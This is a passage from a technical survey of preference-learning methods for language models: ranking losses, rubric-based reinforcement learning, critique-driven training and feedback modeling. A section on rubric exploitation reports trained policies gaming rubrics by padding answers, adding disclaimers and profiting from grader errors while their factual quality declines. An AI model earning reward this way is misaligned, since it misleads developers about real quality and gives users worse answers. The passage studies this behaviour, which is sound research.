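Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train the policy directly on the ranking. They use two models of how judges rank. The multinomial logit model is the Plackett-Luce model applied to responses, with the DPO reward as each response's score. The Mallows-RMJ model depends only on order. A judge picks the best response from a set of $n$ with probability

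$$\frac{\varphi^{k}}{1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{n-1}}$$

where $k$ is the number of better responses in the set, and $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, measures how inconsistent judges are on that prompt. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, a judge picks the better of two responses 67 percent of the time, whether the gap between them is tiny or huge.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on responses ranked by an existing reward model. "Top two" means the training data gave the best two of five responses, in order.

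| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two responses per prompt | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, top two split into pairs | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, two responses per prompt | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

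Training directly on the top-two rankings worked better than splitting them into pairs. With the same rankings and definition of reward, the multinomial logit model beat DPO trained on the split pairs by 7.1 points on the length-adjusted measure and 6.2 points on Arena-Hard.

The advantage of rankings over ordinary comparisons is less certain. On the length-adjusted measure, the best ranking method beat DPO with two responses per prompt by only 0.7 points, so longer responses may account for much of its larger lead on the unadjusted measure. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows-RMJ model achieved most of its gain with two responses per prompt, which suggests the choice of preference model mattered more than the ranking.

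The Mallows-RMJ model did surprisingly well for a method that ignores the strength of preferences. One explanation is that wrong labels affect it less. DPO takes its largest steps on pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the label, and some of those labels are wrong. The Mallows-RMJ loss takes only small steps on those pairs and its largest steps when the policy scores the two responses about equally.

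Longer rankings did not help much. With five responses, the Mallows-RMJ model's unadjusted win rate was 51.2 percent when the data included only the best response, 53.0 percent with the top two, 52.6 percent with the top three and 51.1 percent with a full ranking. The largest difference, 1.9 points, is close to the uncertainty of about 1.7 points in each figure. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise.

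A reward model made all these rankings, so the results don't show how much longer people would take or how many mistakes they would make. A person has to read five responses instead of two to pick the top two, and when the responses are long, this could take more effort than the extra ranking information is worth.

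## Rubrics revised during training

Two responses can tie on overall quality and still differ in ways that matter. Such ties become more common as a model improves, and asking more judges which response is better does little to break them. Asking what one response has that the other lacks can help more, because the answer can become a new rubric criterion.

In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own list of $n$ yes-or-no criteria, and criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$. A language model, the grader, checks a response against every criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

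$$R = \frac{w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the grader finds criterion $i$ satisfied and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights add up to 18 and two responses satisfy the same criteria, so they tie. If a developer adds a criterion with a weight of 2 that only one of them satisfies, that response leads by 2/20, or 0.1. The criterion also applies to every later response to the same prompt, whereas a preference label covers only one pair.

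But a difference between two responses doesn't show which is better. In the methods below, a language model judges whether that difference makes a response better and how much weight it deserves.

### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that reward errors do the most harm among the highest-scoring responses, because training moves most of the probability to those responses. They use the solution from the derivation of DPO, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

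To make this precise, they measure a response's true quality by its rank among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model may put responses in the wrong order, but it gives out the same range of scores. The trained policy then moves equally far from the reference whatever the errors are, and its average true quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds}$$

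where $q(s)$ is the true quality of the response that the reward model scores $s$. This average is also the chance that the trained policy's response beats a random response from the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Error in the reward model | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 89.8% |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 59.5% |

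If the reward model ranks the better half of responses in reverse order, then as the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens, the win rate rises to about 63 percent and then falls back toward 50 percent. This is the usual pattern of over-optimization. Giving the whole better half the same score does less damage, but the win rate still can't exceed 75 percent.

The theory assumes that the reward model's errors depend only on a response's true quality. A reward model that favors long answers breaks this assumption, because it scores two equally good responses differently if one is longer. The theory therefore shows where errors do the most harm, but not which errors a policy will exploit.

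### Refining a rubric on strong responses

The policy being trained rarely writes excellent responses, so a developer has to take them from stronger models. Zhang and colleagues first tried using such responses to train an ordinary reward model for medical questions. When they replaced pairs of the policy's own responses with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the policy's win rate fell from 26.8 to 22.4 percent. Using both kinds of pairs raised it to 30.7 percent, but did not improve the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses physicians' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing. A rubric should be less sensitive to these features, because each criterion checks for something specific.

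Their method refines the rubric for each prompt as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. A grader scores a pool of responses from stronger models with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring responses and revises the rubric to distinguish them. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
4. The grader scores the pool again, and the process repeats with the new top two.

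All of this happens before reinforcement learning begins, and the rubric then stays fixed while the policy trains.

One prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, long use of decongestants, severe chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and call it an emergency. Each scores 18 of 20 points on the initial rubric. The refined rubric adds 2 points for stating that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response does. That response also earns a new point for noting that the clot may affect other nerves, and it scores 25 of 27 points to the other's 22.

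GPT-4.1 used its own medical knowledge to decide that imaging mattered, without being told which response was better. The losing response usefully explained how an infection near the nose can spread to the vein, but the refined rubric gives no credit for this. A different model might have added a criterion for that explanation and reversed the result.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics at several stages of refinement. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family:

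| Responses used to refine the rubric | General win rate | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial rubric) | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair from a strong model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

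GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the criteria. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single refinement peaked early and then declined. With four varied pairs, the decline came much later.

The cause of these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. The researchers measured how often each rubric picked the same winner as GPT-4.1. For pairs of strong responses, agreement rose from 40.3 percent with the initial rubric to 49.2 percent after revision with four pairs from one model. It rose slightly less, to 47.9 percent, after revision with four pairs from many models, although those rubrics produced better policies. The researchers also counted every tie as an error, so a rubric that broke ties at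 random would have seemed more accurate.

### New criteria from the policy's own responses

A fixed rubric can't respond to habits that the policy develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives full credit to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide scores the same as one that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid.

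Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a rubric written by people and adds criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes responses to a prompt, and a second model, the control, writes others. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the control. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
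3. A further prompt merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and these scores become the rewards for that step.

o3-mini is instructed to base every criterion on something in one of the two responses and to look for responses that score well by exploiting a loophole in the rubric. The reward is the same weighted share as before, except that some of the original criteria have negative weights, which subtract from the score when a response does something undesirable. Only the positive weights count toward the total that the score is divided by.

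The policy learns through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response $j$, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely, is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where $R_j$ is its reward. If all 16 responses in a group earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each of them and the policy learns nothing from their scores. A new criterion that half the group satisfies gives those responses an advantage of 1 and the others −1.

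These values don't depend on the weight of the new criterion, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. When the responses in a group tie on every other criterion, a trivial criterion therefore changes the policy as much as an essential one.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training gradient is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric matter, and adding one that doesn't would introduce another error.

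They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts, and separately on expert science prompts. The last column below, a test of difficult science questions, comes from the expert runs:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
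| Criteria added from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat fixed rubrics on all four measures. They also beat a version in which o3-mini saw only one response at a time, which suggests that comparing responses helps it find useful criteria. But response length accounts for much of the gain on AlpacaEval. Fixed rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 points and left the length-adjusted rate almost unchanged. OnlineRubrics improved on fixed rubrics by up to 8.6 points before the adjustment and by 2.4 to 3.5 points after it.

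### Splitting a tied criterion

OnlineRubrics makes new comparisons at every step, whether or not the responses tie. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tie to trigger a more detailed question, but it predicts which of two pieces of code people prefer and doesn't train a policy.

A language model first writes criteria for the task. For each criterion, a judge model compares two pieces of code and returns a verdict that one is better, that they tie, or that the evidence is insufficient. Each tie leads to up to two narrower criteria, and the judge compares the code again on those. If two web pages tied on visual design, for example, the narrower criteria might cover layout and readability of the text. The method then repeats each comparison in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes. A final judge weighs the remaining verdicts.

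A model predicted 60.4 percent of 3,785 human preferences correctly when it compared the two responses directly. Comparing them criterion by criterion raised this to 61.8 percent, and splitting the criteria on which the responses tied raised it to 62.2 percent. The splitting corrected only about 15 more predictions than it made wrong. The full method reached 66.3 percent, and most of the further gain came from written guidance about how human preferences had differed from the judge's. Splitting tied criteria is a sensible way to use the judge, but this experiment gives little evidence that it improves accuracy.

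Li and colleagues also used the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail* as a judge, and it was right only 53.3 percent of the time. They attribute this to scoring each response separately and then comparing the totals. When they changed another rubric method from separate scores to direct comparisons on each criterion, its accuracy rose from 55.0 to 61.8 percent. Criteria may therefore be more useful for comparing two responses directly than for marking each one as pass or fail.

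### Policies that exploit the rubric

More criteria also give a policy more ways to earn reward without improving its answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using fixed rubrics for medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models.

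Some of the reward came from grading errors. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the weak grader's newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent at the end. For the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements.

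A better grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, it rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

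Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria, and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that a response satisfies by including something:

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of content, all kinds | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
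| Presence of safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| What to avoid, all kinds | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Other things to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The drop from 51.6 to 49.6 percent is small, and responses met the criteria on factual errors more often. The ratings without a rubric are stronger evidence of harm. Responses also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. This fits with the policy earning reward by adding material, but the researchers did not test that by changing the balance of the rubrics. On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

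They also propose a way to detect grading errors without a panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, it improved until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The measure can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong.

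### Whether revision prevents the exploitation

Revising a rubric during training only partly answers this objection. It can add criteria, including ones that penalize new undesirable behavior. OnlineRubrics produced some criteria that reward responses for avoiding excessive detail, and criteria against gaming the rubric made up 7.7 percent of the additions that Rezaei and colleagues analyzed.

OnlineRubrics can discourage false claims even though it gives new criteria only positive weights. Under GRPO, rewarding a response for avoiding a false claim has the same effect as penalizing it for making one, because only reward differences within the group matter. Noticing the false claim is harder. If the policy and the control make the same mistake, comparing their responses won't reveal it. Using the initial model as the control should make gradual changes easier to see than using the policy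 from one step earlier. The initial model also produced the higher length-adjusted win rate, but by only 1.1 points.

Revising rubrics doesn't correct grading errors either, and it may cause more of them. One criterion that OnlineRubrics added for a chemistry prompt requires a plausible pathway, established principles, a justification for each step, and a distinction between proven and speculative reactions. A grader could easily give full credit to a response that meets only some of these requirements, and this kind of error was the most common in the later study.

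The direct evidence is mixed. Rezaei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare responses without a rubric. The model's win rate against the initial model was 62.2 percent after training with fixed rubrics and 68.2 percent after training with OnlineRubrics. In the later study by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The two studies used different rubrics, training runs and instructions to the judges. Rezaei and colleagues asked the judge to consider depth and level of detail, while Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to count false claims and mark down padding.

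Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step. A fair test would be to train one policy with fixed rubrics and another with revised ones, then have judges evaluate both policies' outputs without a rubric and check each factual claim.

Developers can also test a criterion before adding it. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with two comparisons. In one, a language model writes a response that satisfies the criterion, then edits it to violate the criterion. In the other, it writes the best response it can while violating the criterion, then edits it to comply. The method keeps the criterion only if a judge prefers the complying version both times.

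The second comparison matters because removing a feature from a response built around it can damage the response even when the feature is unnecessary. In one example, the criterion requires at least two reasoning steps to identify a prime number. Editing a two-step answer to violate this criterion leaves no explanation, so the criterion looks useful. But adding a second step to a strong one-step answer does not improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

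Across nine sets of preference data, rubrics from this method picked the better response 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for the method in *Chasing the Tail*. Without the second comparison, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. When Yang and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.5 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for *Chasing the Tail*. But the two methods were almost equal with Qwen3-4B.

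This filter should remove some criteria that reward padding, although the main experiments did not measure reward hacking. But editing a response to meet a criterion usually makes it longer, so a judge that favors longer answers would approve many criteria that the filter should reject.

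## Written critiques, edits and marked passages

A judge who rejects an answer about a contract may know exactly what is wrong with it, but the preference label records only that the other answer was preferred. In a written critique, the judge can also explain where the answer fails, why, and how to fix it. For example, the judge might write that the third paragraph gives too short a notice period and should use the figure in the contract.

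*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much different levels of detail in feedback help a model fix errors. The researchers planted errors in strong answers to hard questions, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, fixing 49 percent of the errors without feedback, about 60 percent when told only that the answer was wrong, 66 percent when told what the problem was, and 81 percent when told how to fix it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* found that binary choices carry most of the information about general preferences, but they give a model little help in fixing errors like these.

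A better revision improves only one answer. To make the improvement last, developers have to use the text to update the model's parameters.

### Critiques that guide a revision

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sought to overcome a plateau in training with numerical rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on math problems with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Accuracy stopped improving after about 120 steps, and using 32,000 prompts instead of 4,000 made no significant difference. Even the best model failed all four attempts at about 29 percent of the training questions. These questions provide no training signal when every attempt fails, because GRPO uses only differences in reward between attempts at the same question.

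The researchers then asked the trained model to revise its wrong answers. When told only that an answer was wrong, it solved 7.1 percent of these questions. Adding the correct final answer to the feedback did not help (6.9 percent), but step-by-step critiques raised the figure to 55.4 percent, even though only 60 percent of the critiques were valid.

Locating the error in a solution can greatly shorten the search for a correct one. Suppose a solution has 10 steps with 5 options each. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is correct, finding a correct one could take $5^{10}$ attempts, or about 9.8 million. If each critique identifies the first wrong step, the search takes at most about $5 \times 10 = 50$ attempts, and if it also supplies the right step, about 10. These figures exaggerate the benefit, since a trained model doesn't guess at random and real critiques contain mistakes.

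Their method, Critique-GRPO, works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to a question, and a critic scores each one and explains its verdict.
2. If none of them is correct, the policy revises each response with the critique in its prompt.
3. The method adds a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones where possible.
4. The policy trains on the whole group as if it had written every response from the question alone.

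Here a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. With seven failed attempts and one correct revision, the average is 0.125, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The policy now gets a strong training signal from a question that previously gave it none. The method also gives extra weight to parts of the revision that the policy was unlikely to write on its own.

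The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that removes some of its biases.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, also given the correct final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
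| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points for Qwen models over the same models before this training. The gain over Dr. GRPO is smaller, about 4 points, and most of it comes from two small math contests, AMC 2023 (40 questions) and AIME 2024 (30 questions). On the other six tests, the average gain over Dr. GRPO is 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

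The rows for Critique-GRPO give the best estimate of how much the critique's content adds. Replacing a bare verdict with a step-by-step critique improved one model by 2.5 points and the other by 2.2. The training details mattered at least as much. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, including a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely text added 3.1. But that weighting needs revisions to act on, so the critiques account for some of its effect.

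Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 percent when it critiqued its own answers, almost as high as with the GPT-4o critiques used in the main experiments. This suggests that the gains did not come mainly from a stronger model's knowledge.

### Learning to do without the critique

Users want a good answer the first time, without having to criticize a draft. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewarding a model for both its first attempt and its revision usually improved the revisions but did little for the first attempts. They propose two methods, together called RLTF, that use critiques during training to improve the first attempt.

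In self-distillation, the policy learns to produce its revision directly from the original prompt. Let $x_0$ be the prompt, $y_0$ the first attempt, $c$ the critique, and $y_1$ the revision that the policy writes after reading all three. The method adds this term to the ordinary reinforcement learning gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x_0,y_1) - \bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\Big]$$

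Here $R(x_0,y_1)$ is the reward of the revision and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. The critique does not appear in the last factor, so the policy has to learn to write the revision without it.

Subtracting the first attempts' average reward preserves the training signal when critiques work well. If all the revisions are correct and a quarter of the first attempts were, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average would give 0 whenever all the revisions succeed, which happens in 66 percent of groups of eight if each revision succeeds 95 percent of the time.

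An exact gradient for first-attempt performance would also multiply each term by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the prompt that includes the first attempt and the critique. If the critique makes each token of a 200-token revision 5 percent more likely, this ratio is about 1/17,000. Most revisions would have almost no weight in the gradient, and a rare few would have a great deal. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and more accurate without the ratio, even though omitting it biases the gradient.

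Their other method, feedback modeling, trains the policy to predict the critique:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward over both attempts, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task, and $c$ is the critique of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Learning from critiques helps most when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to get one reward, but it can learn from the critique of every failed attempt.

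The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the quality of first attempts, as accuracy on the puzzles and mathematics and as a score out of 10 on the writing tests:

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
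| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on DAPO problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large on two of the three puzzles and on stories, where the test closely resembled the training data. They were much smaller on MATH500 and on WritingBench, which includes kinds of writing that the training data did not cover.

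Song and colleagues also replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, so its gains there depended on the critiques' content as well as on the second attempt. However, the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so some of the improvement may have come from the critic's knowledge.

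### Training on feedback without a reward

Critique-GRPO and RLTF still need a numerical reward to determine which responses to reinforce. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* that such numbers discard information. For example, a reviewer might give 0.8 both to a correct but repetitive response and to a compact one full of typos.

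Their feedback-conditional policy treats the critique as part of the prompt. It learns to predict which response would receive a given comment, by maximizing $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)]$ over responses and the feedback they received. Developers then ask for a response that would earn praise, $c^+$. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c^+) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(c^+ \mid x, y)$$

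Suppose the reference policy writes response A 90 percent of the time and response B 10 percent of the time, and a reviewer would call A "correct and concise" 5 percent of the time and B 60 percent of the time. Asking for a "correct and concise" response then produces B 57 percent of the time. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO, with the log-probability of the praise as the reward.

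A second stage repeatedly prompts the policy for praiseworthy responses, collects new feedback on them from GPT-5-nano, and trains on the result. Average accuracy on five math tests rose from 27.0 percent for the starting model to 28.8 after the first stage and 38.7 after the second. GRPO reached 38.4 with scores from the same reviewer, so the richer feedback did about as well as ordinary rewards on mathematics. Luo and colleagues still relied on some numerical judgments, using correctness to select responses for the first stage and the reviewer's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

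The policy learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, it scored 68.5 percent when asked for a response that would earn praise and 17.1 percent when asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. But asking for concise responses made the second stage unstable. Short answers earned praise for being concise, and training on that praise made the next answers shorter, so response length kept shrinking.

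### Edits and marked passages

For Llama 3, Meta had annotators choose the better of two responses and then either edit it or prompt the model to improve it (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Some of the preference data therefore ranked an edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. An edit is useful when the two original responses share a flaw, because comparing them can't show the policy how to avoid it.

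Editing a long response takes effort. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators instead highlight the passages they like or dislike and tick reasons from a list. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the responses, then rewrites one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Each version forms a preference pair with the one before it. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per response, so 277 responses produced 1,303 pairs.

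The researchers trained the same model on different kinds of pairs and compared the results with Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two whole responses, ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and complete rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
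| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The 169-point lead of stepwise edits over whole-response comparisons corresponds to a win rate of about 73 percent on the usual Elo scale. The human test used only 40 prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The AI judge's ratings, from 138 prompts, show a clearer advantage.

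Most of the benefit came from rewriting the disliked passages. Complete rewrites did nearly as well as stepwise edits, and the difference was not statistically significant, so a developer could ask for all the changes at once.

Marking passages and giving reasons added only 9 percent to the time annotators took to compare two long responses, raising it from 419 to 455 seconds, because they had to read both closely in either case. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking passages yields 10.4 pairs in that time instead of one, but the pairs overlap heavily. Using all 1,303 stepwise pairs instead of 277 raised the human rating by only 14 points.

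The researchers assumed that each new version was better without checking every edit, although fixing one passage can leave it inconsistent with the rest. The two versions in an edited pair also share most of their text, and ordinary DPO sometimes failed completely on stepwise pairs, so the researchers used a different loss for the edited pairs.

These times are the only direct measurement of human effort here, because language models wrote the critiques in the experiments with Critique-GRPO, RLTF and the feedback-conditional policy. Comments users make during ordinary conversations cost nothing to collect, but many reflect one user's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted such comments from real conversations, a language model judged only 48 percent relevant to other users with the same question.

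### When a judge misses the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that pairwise comparisons can hide the value of feedback. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each revised the same 2,000 responses with planted errors and 1,000 from real conversations, once with feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision resolved the issue raised in the feedback. It also chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

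| Data and revising model | Issue resolved with feedback | Issue resolved without feedback | Judge preferred revision with feedback | Judge preferred revision without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% |

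Feedback helped resolve the issue in all four cases, but the judge preferred revisions made without it in three of them. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because the revision made without feedback may be better in other ways when both fix the error. The researchers looked at pairs where only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue. For planted errors, the judge chose that revision 81 percent of the time when Qwen3-8B had written the pair, but only 55 percent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. In real conversations, the figures were 54 percent for Qwen3-8B and 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

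The planted errors are the stronger evidence, because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check on them but agreed with it only slightly better than chance on the real conversations. The researchers did not collect human choices between the revisions, because people in a small trial found the comparison very difficult. They also did not train any models, so their expectation that the same bias affects training is untested.

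Judges seem to miss the same errors models fail to fix by themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected one 88 percent of the time if it could fix the error itself without feedback, and 72 percent of the time if it needed feedback. A stronger judge helps only to the extent that it can find errors the revising model can't.

When a planted error was the only change, the judge preferred the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96 percent of the time. Revisions also change wording, structure and tone, and these differences can distract from the error. Comparing versions that differ in a single edit should therefore be more reliable than comparing two full rewrites.

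A developer who tested feedback with Gemini 3 Flash and relied on the judge's choices would conclude that the feedback made the answers worse. Training on those choices could also make a policy more likely to produce polished responses that still contain the error. This problem matters less for the math and puzzle results above, which depend on whether answers are correct. The creative writing results are less certain because they depend on a judge's overall impression.

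A better evaluation would give the judge the feedback and ask whether the revision resolves that issue. Developers should check separately for new errors, since a revision can follow the feedback and still damage the rest of the answer. To test a trained policy, they can collect new prompts that tend to cause the same mistakes and count how often the policy's first attempt avoids them.

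## Choosing the form of feedback by expected information

A developer who can ask for comparisons, rankings, critiques or edits can choose which to ask for next by estimating the expected information gain of each. This is how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward, on average. Estimating it requires a single model of how people give these very different kinds of feedback.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

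Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, developed such a model for robots. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options with a high reward but sometimes make mistakes. If $C$ is the set of options, the probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

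The function $\psi$, called the grounding, translates an option into the behavior it stands for, because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a push or a sentence. The number $\kappa$ is the person's reliability ($\beta$ in the robotics papers). A person with reliability 0 chooses at random, and one with very high reliability almost always chooses the best option. If the options are two responses and $\kappa$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

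Other forms of feedback differ in their options and grounding:

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
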